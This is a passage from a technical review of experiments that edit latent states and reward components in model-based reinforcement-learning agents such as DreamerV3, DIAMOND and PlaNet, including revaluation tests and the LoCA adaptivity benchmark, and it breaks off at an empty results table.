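3. Fit a linear map that takes the discs' current positions and velocities, together with the requested change, and gives an amount to add along each direction.
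4. For a new case, add that combination to the state once, then let the model predict 12 more steps with no observations and no further edits.

Edits along one or two directions failed the researchers' criteria, and four was the smallest number of directions they tested that passed. They then froze the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models. To pass, a model had to meet every criterion in at least 80% of cases, both when the discs never touched and when the unedited future included a collision. The rates were 87% and 91% for the first model, 100% and 92% for the second, and 71% and 97% for the third, so two of the three passed. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time did not produce the requested future. The same four directions also worked for changes to both velocity components at once, with a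 median of 90% of cases passing, although Liu and Chen had fitted the map only on changes to one component.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a belief edit with a trustworthy label. The edit has a specific content and makes the model depart from what it observed, and a control push of the same size in another direction doesn't have the same effect. But the conditions were favourable. The model received object positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers, so it never had to interpret an image, and its training data included trajectories with the same kind of velocity change that the edits later imitated.

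Even in this setting, edits to position did not pass. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The edited predictions met the basic accuracy test in all three models, but so did predictions made after random edits or no edit at all. None of the models passed the test of whether the edit was specific to the intended disc. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a second paper on the same kind of model, gives the discs' radius as 0.25. Even the largest shift was therefore less than a disc's radius, and the accuracy test may have been too lenient to detect it. Without the no-edit control, an experimenter would have recorded these as successful belief edits.

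### A correction copied from the real image

Yao and colleagues, whose test of z and h was described earlier, also asked how much of the benefit of editing the state remains after the editing stops. They used the world models DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, the last of which runs a transformer over a history of latent states. The tasks were Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game.

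Their edits repair a belief, whereas the corridor's object swap installs a false one. The model first processes real images, then predicts four steps without any, and by then its predictions may have drifted from what really happened. The editor changes the model's internal activations once, during the next prediction, and the model then runs for eight more steps on its own.

The most informative edit is the reference patch. The experimenters run the same network with the real image for that step, take the activation it computes, and insert it in place of the drifted one. In DreamerV3, that activation is a 32 × 16 array of scores from which the model draws z. The patch replaces the scores predicted from h alone with those the encoder computes from the real image. It leaves h unchanged, so information from the real image enters the model only through z, at that one step. Because the patch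 needs the correct activation in advance, it isn't a practical way to edit, but it measures how much a correction at that site could achieve.

To isolate the effect of an edit, Yao and colleagues run the model twice from the same moment, with the same actions and the same random numbers, and edit only one of the runs. They score each predicted image against the real one from 0 to 100. In Cartpole, for example, the score is how far the predicted cart and pole overlap the real ones. If q(k) is the score k steps after the edit, the two measures are:

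immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = average of [q_edited(k) − q_unedited(k)] over k = 1, …, 8

One CoinRun case in STORM, chosen as an illustration, shows why both the second measure and the unedited run are necessary. The reference patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% in the edited run and 61.3% in the unedited run, so the edit still raised accuracy by 8.7 points. Without the unedited run, the correction might seem to have disappeared, because 70.0% is lower than the accuracy before the edit.

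The full test covered 229 moments from 133 episodes or game levels, with three random seeds each. The table gives average gains in points, which are comparable only within a task.

| World model | Task | Reference patch, immediate | Reference patch, sustained | Best of ten fitted editors, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
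| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch improved later predictions in all nine combinations. The gain shrank as the prediction went on in five of them and grew in the other four. Three of those four were in Cartpole, where a small error in the pole's angle can lead to larger errors later, so an early correction may become more valuable with time. The gains were smallest for DreamerV3, perhaps because its unedited predictions had less error to correct. In CoinRun, at least, they were the most accurate of the three.

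A single edit to the state can have lasting effects in three quite different world models, if the experimenter already knows what the state should be.

### Editors that have to estimate the correction

The results in the last column of the table are less encouraging. The ten fitted editors could use the real image at the moment of the edit, but not the activation that the network computes from it, so they had to infer the correction from 15 to 36 training examples per task. The simplest editor adds the average correction from the training examples. Others run a linear probe backwards or predict the correction by regression. Another, LoReFT, learns a few directions in the activations and a rule for moving along them, by minimising the error in the edited image.

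The reference patch beat the best of these editors in eight of the nine combinations, although its lead for STORM in Crafter is no longer clear after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yao and colleagues also compared each editor's sustained gain on the validation data, which they had used to choose its settings, with its gain on new test data. In 68 of the 90 cases (ten editors in nine combinations), the editor did worse on the test data, and in 25 it went from helping to harming. For example, a probe-based editor for DIAMOND in Crafter gained 4.6 points on the validation data but lost 1.1 on the test data.

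Part of this drop is unsurprising, since settings chosen because they did best on a small sample tend to do worse on the next one, and the validation sample in Crafter was six moments. More data might produce much better editors. But these results matter for anyone who plans to generate thousands of site labels automatically, because two edits by the same editor to the same component get the same label even if one corrects the model's representation of the scene and the other damages it.

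An edit can fail because its direction or size is wrong. To partly separate these causes, the researchers rescaled the reference patch to the length of the fitted edit, which kept the correct direction. For DIAMOND in Crafter, LoReFT gained 0.2 points, the rescaled patch gained 0.5, and the full patch gained 10.8, so LoReFT's main problem was that it changed too little. For STORM in Cartpole, LoReFT gained 0.6 points and the rescaled patch gained 10.0, so LoReFT's direction was wrong.

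The exception in the table is DreamerV3 in Cartpole, where LoReFT gained 3.2 points and the reference patch only 0.9. A random edit of the same length gained 0.2, so the direction of LoReFT's edit mattered. Yao and colleagues did not identify what produced the gain, but they also ran a control in which they asked the editors to leave the predicted image unchanged. LoReFT still gained 3.22 points, the same as when the request described the real image. LoReFT therefore seems to apply a correction that suits this model in this task, largely regardless of the request.

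That would make it useful for prediction but a poor training example for an edit classifier. Nobody could state which fact about the scene the edit installed in the model, even though it has the highest sustained gain of any DreamerV3 edit in the table. In a second control, for DreamerV3 in Crafter, the team copied the reference patch from an image eight steps out of date. This lowered the score of the edited prediction by 0.5 points, as expected from stale information, yet the sustained gain was still 0.4, a third of what the correct image gave. Better later predictions are therefore not enough to show that an edit installed the intended content.

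Yao and colleagues also trained a version of LoReFT on the errors in the four predictions after the edit instead of the error in the edited prediction. Of nine combinations, it beat the original in three on immediate gain, five on sustained gain, and six on gain over steps 17 to 24. Sustained gain improved most for DIAMOND in Cartpole, from 0.3 to 3.2 points, but there too, the editor gained just as much when asked to change nothing. In CoinRun, the new version lowered the score of DIAMOND's edited prediction by 8.7 points. Training an editor for lasting effects can make its effects last longer without ensuring that they are the intended ones.

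### Where the edit is one step later

To find out which part of a model keeps an edit going, Yao and colleagues took the edited run one step after the edit and set a single component back to its value in the unedited run. They then averaged the remaining gain over steps 9 to 24. For the reference patch in Cartpole, the results were:

| World model | Nothing restored | Newest output restored | Memory restored |
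|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

The newest output is z in DreamerV3 and STORM, and the newest generated frame in DIAMOND. The memory is h in DreamerV3, the transformer's stored history in STORM, and the three earlier frames in DIAMOND. Restoring the newest output and the memory together reproduced the unedited future exactly.

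In DreamerV3, the edit entered through z and persisted in h, and restoring h removed about 90% of the gain. DIAMOND has no hidden memory, so the edit persists only because the model takes its own altered image as part of its past input. In STORM, both components contribute substantially.

Restoring one component creates a combination of z and h that the model might never reach by itself, so part of the loss could come from the mismatch. For DreamerV3 in Cartpole, this part looks small. Restoring h caused a loss of 0.15 points after a random edit of equal length, compared with 1.10 after the reference patch. The evidence elsewhere is weaker, since only five of the twelve such comparisons showed a clear difference. Yao and colleagues warn that the method does not isolate a pure variable such as the angle of the pole.

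A label that names the edited site therefore soon goes out of date for an edit classifier. "Edited z at step 0" correctly describes what the experimenter did, but when the classifier measures the state at step 1 or later, z may look normal and the edit is now in h, which the experimenter never touched. It would be safer to label the change in the whole latent state, record when the edit happened, and include measurements from several later steps. How long the label applies should also depend on the architecture. If real frames were coming in, DIAMOND's altered frame would leave its four-frame window within four steps, while DreamerV3's h has no fixed limit on how long it can retain an edit.

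The component that holds an edit may also be a bad place to read it. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) used linear probes to try to recover task variables from four trained DreamerV3 models. Only one of six candidate sites passed in all four models: the scores from which the model draws z after it has processed the image. The sampled z, h, and the two together failed in every model. Even with up to 1,024 samples, z did not match the scores. The failure of h is not very surprising, because the model updates h before it receives the current image. An experimenter who wants to confirm a belief edit in DreamerV3 with a linear probe should probably read the scores, even though the edit persists in h and the actor receives only h and the sampled z. A more flexible probe might do better on the other sites.

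An edit can also shift to other directions within a single component. Chen and Liu followed the four-direction velocity edit from their earlier study for 12 steps after applying it. At each step they subtracted the unedited state from the edited one and measured how much of the difference still lay along the original four directions. After one step, those directions held between 0.8% and 13.7% of the difference's squared length, depending on the model. Four directions chosen at random out of 192 would hold about 2%, so in some models almost none of the difference remained along the original directions.

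The edit had not dissolved, however. The Jacobian of a recurrent model is a matrix, J, that gives the effect of a small change in the current state on the next state. If U holds the four original directions, the directions k steps later should be roughly

Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁ J₀ U

with each Jacobian computed along the unedited run. After one step these new directions captured between 87% and 97% of the difference, and after 12 steps between 88% and 98%. Chen and Liu also checked that this moving remnant still did its job. They took the unedited state at a later step, added the correction that the Jacobians predicted, and let the model continue. Across nine trained models, the restarted predictions typically recovered between 74% and 103% of the original edit's improvement. A different recurrent network, an LSTM with a state of 384 numbers, gave similar results with six directions, although there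 the researchers computed the initial correction from the correct edited state.

The directions used to make an edit are much more stable. Liu and Chen fitted the directions and the map at step 7, then used them unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and two of three models passed each time. So an experimenter can make the edit the same way at different steps, at least over a few steps, but cannot use the same four directions to detect it afterwards. A classifier that learned to recognise "velocity edit" as a fixed direction would miss most of the edit one step later. Learning one set of directions for each step would not work either, because the new directions also depend on the trajectory.

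Small trial edits also don't reliably predict the effects of large ones. Chen and Liu used one linear map, computed at the unedited state, to estimate how the full edit would change the next eight predictions. The typical error ranged from 19% to 116% of the true change, and in every model it was larger in cases with collisions.

### Predictions without actions

These experiments all measure what a world model predicts, but none records what an agent would do with the prediction. Yao and colleagues gave both runs in each comparison the same actions so that a difference in actions couldn't explain a difference in images. Liu and Chen set every action to zero. In terms of the corridor, they measured the columns for the decoded scene and the predicted next cell, but not the one for the agent's choice. They also didn't score predicted reward, which would have needed no extra training because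 DreamerV3 has a reward head that reads the edited state.

Benfeghoul and colleagues did pass an edited DreamerV3 state to the actor, but they weren't trying to install a particular fact that the action could confirm or contradict.

The closest experiment that measures the agent's behavior comes from robotics. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of networks that generate a video of the future together with the robot's actions. They ran each network on normal inputs and on inputs with a shifted camera, a displaced gripper or added image noise. The difference in activations gave them a direction for steering the network to counteract the disturbance. Their controller monitors how far the activations are from the normal range and corrects them repeatedly while the network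 computes. This steering made two of the three networks more robust at handling objects. It had little effect on the third, whose activations for normal and disturbed inputs were hard to separate even before steering.

This shows that editing activations inside a network that also predicts video can change how well a robot performs a task. It doesn't yield a labelled belief edit, for two reasons. The video and the actions come from the same activations, so when a robot succeeds after the edit, the edit may have improved its estimate of where the gripper is or adjusted its movements directly. The correction is also continuous, so success doesn't show whether a single edit would have lasted. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports edits that redirect an agent's behaviour over whole episodes, but that agent is an end-to-end policy.

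The missing experiment would make one specific edit, such as Liu and Chen's change of velocity, in an agent that plans at decision time, and record the agent's next action. It would include random, wrong-object and no-edit controls. If the agent did not respond, the result could still be hard to interpret. In three models trained on a running robot, Vakalis could read the robot's speed from the latent state, but the models' predictions of how different actions would change that speed were worse than predicting no change. In an agent that plans with such a model, the edit might fully change the belief and the agent might still choose the wrong action.

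Vakalis therefore runs the tests in a fixed order, which would also suit edits. The first tests whether a probe can read the variable from the model's state, and the second tests whether the probe can detect an action's real effect on that variable. Vakalis judges the model's own predictions only if both tests succeed. In three trained TD-MPC2 models, every case failed one of the first two tests. These models would be natural candidates for the missing experiment because they plan at decision time.

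## Experiments that change only the reward

Editing the latent state requires estimating which numbers to change, but an experimenter can often write a new reward function in one line, such as "1 at the cheese and 0 everywhere else". Getting the agent to use that function is harder, because a learned reward head takes hundreds of unnamed numbers as input and nobody knows how to express "at the cheese" in terms of them.

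### Replacing the reward function by hand

Tamassia and colleagues get round this with a neurosymbolic world model, which is DreamerV3 with different reward and continuation heads. A small network reads the latent state and outputs probabilities for a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. A reward function supplied by the experimenter then takes these properties as its only input. With u standing for the named properties, the model's reward prediction is

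p(r ∣ h, z) = Σ p_rule(r ∣ u) p_net(u ∣ h, z)

summed over all values of u. Training adjusts p_net, and the experimenter can replace p_rule at any time. If the reward is 1 in a goal cell and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to

P(r = 1) = P(x = x_goal) × P(y = y_goal)

If the network gives each coordinate a probability of 0.95 when the agent is at the goal, the predicted reward there is about 0.9.

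The named properties have to cover everything the reward depends on, but they don't have to describe the whole scene. In the grid tasks, they include the agent's position but not the direction it faces. The agent needs that direction to decide whether to turn, but can still get it from the latent state. The method also assumes that the world works the same way under the old and new rewards.

The team trained models on one goal in each of five environments, then moved the goal. Two environments were four-room grids seen from above, and two were three-dimensional versions seen from the agent's position. In these four, the goal moved from the centre of the top-right room to the centre of the bottom-left one. The fifth was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares, and its targets moved to the opposite side. During training, some models received the true properties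 at every step (full supervision), some received them only at a few places, such as the centre of each room (partial supervision), and some never received them.

After the reward changed, the agent planned without retraining, using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. Each environment had easy, medium and hard versions of the new task, with nine episodes of each. The agent succeeded in 75.6% of episodes with full supervision and 69.6% with partial supervision. The same search in a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the failures probably came from the search rather than the learned model or the new reward.

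The agent had the new reward function in every episode, but its behaviour reflected this much less on harder tasks. With full supervision, it succeeded in 42 of 45 easy episodes and 23 of 45 hard ones, and it never succeeded on the hard task in the larger three-dimensional environment. Someone who saw only the hard episodes might conclude that the reward change had only partly taken effect.

Of the experiments on Dreamer-type agents described here, this one replaces the reward function most directly, but it also changes a belief. Tamassia and colleagues replace the continuation function too, because an episode that used to end at the old goal should now end at the new one. Continuation is a prediction about the world, so replacing it is a belief edit. An experimenter could replace only the reward function, but the agent would then still expect the episode to end at the old goal and might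 expect to collect the new reward repeatedly.

The network that recognises the named properties can also be wrong. With partial supervision, it is given the true coordinates at only a few places, and it may learn to output one of those places wherever the agent is. Suppose it outputs the centre of the bottom-left room when the agent is in a doorway. This does no harm while the goal is in the top-right room, but once the goal moves to the bottom-left room, the model predicts a reward in the doorway. Tamassia and colleagues raise this as a risk and suggest adding a loss term that discourages overconfident predictions. Moving the goal would still be a reward edit, because it changes only the reward function and not the latent state or dynamics, but the agent would be pursuing a different reward from the one the experimenter wrote.

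### Relabelling stored experience

An ordinary DreamerV3 has no named properties, so it has to learn a new reward from examples. The method for this comes from Plan2Explore, an agent that explores before it receives a reward function (*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*). The experimenter uses the new reward function to label every step in the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience, then trains a new reward head on these labels.

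Across 20 control tasks, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout. Plan2Explore's buffer held unusually varied experience because it had explored by seeking out situations in which five small models made different predictions about what would come next. In another relabelling test, a Dreamer agent's data came only from learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward. On running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward, this agent did about as well as one with randomly collected data. An agent can't learn much from a new reward function about situations missing from its buffer.

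Tamassia and colleagues relabelled DreamerV3's experience for the new goals and tested two versions of the agent. In the first, they froze the world model except for new reward and continuation heads, and trained a new actor and critic. In the second, they let the whole world model continue to learn. The first version did not adapt in any of the five environments, and the second adapted only in the smaller grid. The neurosymbolic models did much better after the same kind of imagination training. With full supervision they adapted almost immediately in all five environments, and with partial supervision they struggled only in the larger three-dimensional one. Even the models without supervision, which needed relabelling like DreamerV3, adapted in four of the five.

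These results don't show that DreamerV3's reward can't be changed separately from the rest of the agent, because there are other possible explanations. In Sokoban and the larger grid, DreamerV3 never reliably learned the original task, so there was no competent agent to redirect. The reward was also very sparse, so the relabelled buffer may have contained only a few rewarded steps. Or the frozen latent state may have lacked information that the new reward head needed. The experiment measured the agents' returns, which would be low if either the new reward head or the new actor had failed.

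### Revaluation tests

Psychologists face the same problem with people and animals, whose reward estimates they can't read directly. Their revaluation tests change one fact about the world and then check whether the subject's choices change. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the best-known experiment of this kind, by Momennejad and colleagues (2017). That experiment has the same design as the one with exchanged rewards or stimuli in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*.

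At first, stimulus 1 leads to 3, then 5, then $10, and stimulus 2 leads to 4, then 6, then $1, so participants come to prefer 1. One of two changes follows:

- **Reward revaluation.** Stimulus 3 still leads to 5 and 4 still leads to 6, but 5 now pays $1 and 6 pays $10.
- **Transition revaluation.** The payments stay the same, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5.

Either change makes 2 the better choice, but participants don't see 1 or 2 again until they have to choose between them.

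A model-free agent stores only values, and nothing has caused it to update its values of 10 for stimulus 1 and 1 for stimulus 2, so it still chooses stimulus 1 after either change. A model-based agent works out what each starting stimulus now leads to and chooses stimulus 2.

An agent with a successor representation switches after the reward change but not after the transition change, because of how it learns M(s, s′), the discounted visits it expects to make to s′ from s. Each time it moves from s to a next state n, it updates the row of M for s:

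M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + η[1(n = s′) + γM(n, s′) − M(s, s′)]

Here η is a learning rate, and 1(n = s′) is 1 if the next state was s′ and 0 otherwise. The update changes only the row for the state the agent just left, and that determines what the agent can adapt to.

Without discounting, M(1, 5) and M(2, 6) both equal 1 after the first phase. In reward revaluation, these entries are still correct, so the agent only has to learn the new rewards. State 1 is now worth 1 × $1 and state 2 is worth 1 × $10, so the agent switches to state 2. In transition revaluation, the agent updates the rows for states 3 and 4, but it doesn't update the rows for states 1 and 2 because it never returns to them. It correctly values state 3 at $1 but still values state 1 at $10, even though state 1 leads only to state 3.

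The update has the same form as model-free value learning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this similarity to explain how choices can look model-based without step-by-step planning. An agent can therefore pass a reward revaluation test without searching through a dynamics model.

A third test, policy revaluation, changes a reward in a place the agent has learned to avoid. Suppose start 1 leads to a room with $5 behind the left door and nothing behind the right one, and start 2 leads to $7. The agent learns to choose start 2, and to go left in the room. The experimenter then puts it in the room, where it discovers that the right door now pays $10. Start 1 is now the better choice, but the agent's successor representation for start 1 still reflects its old policy of going left. M(1, right door) is therefore close to zero,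 and the agent still values start 1 at $5. It fails to adapt even though only a reward has changed, just as it fails to when a transition changes.

| Change | Model-free agent | Successor representation | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | keeps old choice | switches | switches |
| Transition revaluation | keeps old choice | keeps old choice | switches |
| Policy revaluation | keeps old choice | keeps old choice | switches |

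People showed a mixture of these patterns, adapting to both reward and transition revaluation but doing significantly better with reward. A model-based learner that picked up new rewards faster than new transitions would show the same difference, so Momennejad and colleagues also tested policy revaluation, in which only a reward changes. Such a learner should therefore do well, but people did about as badly as they had in transition revaluation. The researchers concluded that people combine model-based learning with a successor representation.

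Carvalho and colleagues describe another explanation, that a learner might track how its estimates vary together. If it had learned that its estimates for states 1 and 3 are linked, it would also adjust its estimate for state 1 when state 3 started leading somewhere new. It could then partly adapt to a transition change without model-based simulation.

Musial and colleagues repeated the tests in 2026 with 520 people, who moved through ten-state environments set in a virtual bar or apartment. Standard model-based learning, model-free learning and mixtures of the two could not explain the results. The researchers favour something like a successor representation that assumes random choices. But they still consider it possible that people learned about rewards faster than about transitions, the explanation that policy revaluation was meant to rule out.

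The table above also shows why an edit classifier can't rely on these tests alone. A model-based agent switches after all three changes, so its choice doesn't indicate which change happened. Switching would point to a reward change only if the experimenter already knew that the agent used a successor representation.

### The local change test

In Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, the same idea becomes a test for artificial agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. It is a simpler version of a test that Van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2020. The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, and a zone around T1 that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has two main phases:

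1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts from anywhere and learns the task.
2. T1 pays 1 and T2 still pays 2. During training, the agent starts only inside the T1 zone, so it sees the new reward but never revisits the rest of the environment.

In both phases, the experimenters regularly pause learning to test the agent from starting points across the environment. They call an agent adaptive if its return is close to the best possible in both phases.

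Changing just one reward reverses the best choice in almost every state. The grid version of the test uses γ = 0.97, and 0.97²³ is just under one half. If we ignore random moves, T1 is therefore the better goal in the first phase unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. In the second phase, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. To adapt, an agent has to combine what it has just learned about T1 with what it remembers about everywhere else.

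Wan and colleagues first tried three simple model-based agents, which store their models as tables. Two of them learn one-step estimates of transitions and rewards, and update the value of a state by

V(s) ← maxₐ [r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ ∣ s, a) V(s′)]

where r̂ and p̂ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, and the sum runs over next states s′. The agent mb-1-r applies this update to states chosen at random, while mb-1-c applies it only to the state it is in. The third agent, mb-2-r, also picks states at random, but its model predicts the state and reward two steps ahead.

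All three learned the first task about equally well, but only mb-1-r adapted in the second phase. The other two illustrate the first two of four failure modes:

- **Values updated only where the agent is.** In the second phase mb-1-c never leaves the T1 zone, so the values of all other states still reflect the old reward of 4.
- **Predictions that depend on the old policy.** What happens two steps ahead depends on the agent's second action. Outside the zone, mb-2-r's model still assumes that this action will be one the old policy would choose.

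The agent mb-1-c is the clearest case of a correct reward component that fails to affect behaviour. Its reward table starts the second phase with an estimate of 4 for reaching T1, and ten arrivals at a learning rate of 0.2 would bring that down to about 1.3. By the end, the whole table should be almost exactly right, because no other reward changed. Its transition estimates also still cover the whole environment. The agent therefore has all the information it needs to choose T2, but it never uses it to update the values outside the zone.

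The team also tested Sarsa(λ), a model-free algorithm with no reward component. It failed too, but earned more in the second phase than the two failed model-based agents, even though their reward estimates had changed. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. mb-1-c probably did this because states just outside the zone kept their high old values while states inside it had low new ones, so the agent approached the zone but did not go in.

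An agent that uses a successor representation would probably also fail LoCA, even though only a reward changes. In the first phase the agent mostly learns to go to T1, so M predicts almost no visits to T2 from most places. That makes LoCA resemble policy revaluation for this agent. The problem is a more extreme version of the one with mb-2-r, because M depends on the old policy at every future step instead of just the next one.

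### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The agents saw images of a two-part arm and had to hold its tip over one of two targets. In one version, the agents kept all their old experience after the reward changed. In the other, the researchers emptied the replay buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither agent adapted in either version.

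To find out why, the researchers mapped the reward that each agent predicted for different positions of the arm. The maps showed a different error in each version of DreamerV2, and PlaNet's looked similar. These errors are the third and fourth failure modes:

- **Interference from old experience.** With a full buffer, DreamerV2 continued to train on recordings in which T1 paid 4, and its prediction for T1 stayed too high.
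- **Catastrophic forgetting.** With an emptied buffer, it learned the correct reward for T1 but lost its predictions for the rest of the environment.

Unlike mb-1-c, these agents had reward heads that were actually wrong. The agents in these experiments all failed the same behavioural test, but their reward components were in very different conditions:

| Agent | Reward prediction after the change | Why it failed |
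|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | none | stores only values |
| mb-1-c | should be correct everywhere | did not update values outside the T1 zone |
| mb-2-r | correct near T1, tied to the old policy elsewhere | model assumes the old policy |
| DreamerV2, buffer kept | too high at T1 | old rewards still in training data |
| DreamerV2, buffer emptied | correct at T1, wrong elsewhere | forgot the rest of the environment |

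An agent that doesn't respond to a change in reward may have no reward component, one that the change never reached, or one that changed as intended without affecting the agent's actions. Unchanged behaviour therefore gives an edit classifier only weak evidence about what an edit did. The reward maps were much more informative, but the researchers could make them only because they knew where the reward head was.

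MuZero, another agent with a learned model, also failed the original version of the test. It searches a few steps ahead and uses a value function beyond that. Wan and colleagues attribute its failure to value estimates that it saved in its replay buffer and did not recompute when the reward changed. The agent mb-1-c failed for a similar reason.

### Two repairs

These failures of Dreamer-type agents can be fixed. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), the agent discards old experience only near its new experience. It first explores at random and learns a distance measure that puts two states close together if one action leads from one to the other. When a neighbourhood is full, a new sample replaces the oldest one there. Old samples in which T1 gave a reward of 4 therefore disappear, while samples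 from other places remain.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on whole sequences of steps, so the researchers deleted only the outdated rewards and kept the images and actions around them. The dynamics model can then still learn from the old transitions without training the reward head on the old rewards. With this change, both agents adapted and came close to the best possible return. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, which is correct, whereas it predicted about 2.5 when trained with a large ordinary buffer.

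Whether an agent appears adaptive in a single test can also depend on when the test takes place. In a small grid world, a simpler agent with a very large ordinary buffer came close to the best return early in the second phase and then got worse. For a while, its buffer held plenty of new rewards from T1 and enough old experience from everywhere else. The agent forgot once the old experience dropped out of the buffer.

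*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) makes the repair by dividing up the reward head instead. The agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own head. In these tasks, this always produced three heads, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. When the agent detects an unfamiliar reward, it identifies the state's group and clears that group's outdated samples. It then freezes the encoder, the dynamics model, the decoder and the predictor of when an episode ends, and retrains only the affected reward head. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with this design adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer.

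Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding noise to the rewards and, in one variant, making the T1 zone slippery in the second phase. They report similar results. Since the agent retrains only a reward head after the change, its dynamics model presumably never learned about the slipping. It could still do well because the best plan from outside the zone is to go to T2, and from inside the zone the agent can only go to T1. Passing the test therefore shows only that the agent has correct beliefs about what it needs for the choice, which may not include everything that changed.

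All of this work used agents that have since been replaced. More recent tests by Tamassia and colleagues include DreamerV3 but are not a rerun of LoCA. Relabelling gives every recorded step its new reward, so outdated rewards, which explain DreamerV2's failures, can't explain DreamerV3's failures in these tests.

### Learning a new reward and editing activations

Changing the environment's reward doesn't necessarily produce a reward edit in the agent. If an agent keeps training in the usual way after the change, its encoder and dynamics model may change too, because they share a loss with the reward head. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, only the reward at T1 changed in the task. The retrained DreamerV2 still isn't a clean example of changed reward, because with an emptied buffer its reward predictions also changed in places where the task hadn't.

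PlaNet with separate reward heads comes much closer. It has no actor or value function to retrain, and everything else in its world model is frozen, so the only weights that change belong to one reward head. The agent uses the changed head at its next decision. Its planner can also look far enough ahead, since Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues put the average distance to a target at about 25 actions and Wan and colleagues had set PlaNet's planning horizon to 50. This agent could give an edit classifier reliably labelled examples of reward changes that visibly affect behaviour.

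These experiments, however, change weights, stored data or, in the neurosymbolic model, a line of code, rather than activations. A classifier trained on them alongside one-step edits to the latent state might learn to recognise retraining, or how long an edit lasts, instead of learning to tell belief edits from reward edits.

With the neurosymbolic model, an experimenter could change the reward through an activation edit that has a known label. Suppose the model's reward function gives a reward of 1 in column 8, row 8 of a grid, and the experimenter wants the agent to go to column 2, row 2. The experimenter could swap the network's outputs for columns 2 and 8, and do the same for the rows, rather than rewrite the goal's coordinates. The reward function would still multiply the numbers in the positions for column 8 and row 8, but those numbers would now be the probabilities that the agent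 is in column 2 and row 2. For every latent state, the predicted reward would be the same as if the goal had been moved.

If the experimenter applied the swap only to the copy of those outputs that goes to the reward function, leaving the continuation function's copy unchanged, it would be a reward edit by function, like the earlier swap of two objects in the copy that only the reward head receives. An agent that plans by tree search could act on the swap at its next decision, provided the swap stayed in place for every imagined state in the search.

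## Evidence that the parts mix belief and value

An experimenter knows everything in a reward function they wrote by hand, but most modular agents learn their components in training. A name such as "dynamics model" or "reward head" then describes only what a component outputs. The value function could contain some of the agent's expectations about the future, and the latent state could keep only the facts that affect reward. An experimenter could therefore edit exactly the intended component and still be wrong about whether the edit changed the agent's beliefs or its reward.

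### Does the dynamics model predict what happens?

In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a faithful latent world model by two conditions. The first is that prediction agrees with later perception:

f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

Here f̂ is the dynamics model, and zₜ₊₁ is the latent state that the agent infers after seeing the next observation. The second condition is that different states of the environment never produce the same latent state. Neither condition involves reward, and both apply only after the agent has seen a few observations, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving.

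To test the first condition, they give the dynamics model the latent state at the start of an episode and the full list of actions, and let it predict H steps without further observations. Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, compares the result with what the agent infers from the real observations:

LRC(H) = R²(inferred latent state at step H, predicted latent state at step H)

R² is reported as a percentage, so a perfect score is 100%. A model could score well even if its latent states held almost no information, so the researchers also trained small networks to decode positions and velocities from the latent states.

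The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. LeWM learns an encoder and a dynamics model by predicting its own next latent state, without using rewards or reconstructing images. To let it choose actions, they added a planner that decodes each predicted latent state into physical quantities and measures their distance from a goal. The tasks were simple: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher). Some agents received the physical state as numbers and others received images. Each LRC score covers 1,000 episodes of mostly random actions and is averaged over several training runs.

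Some of the CartPole results show how far prediction and performance can come apart:

| Agent | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
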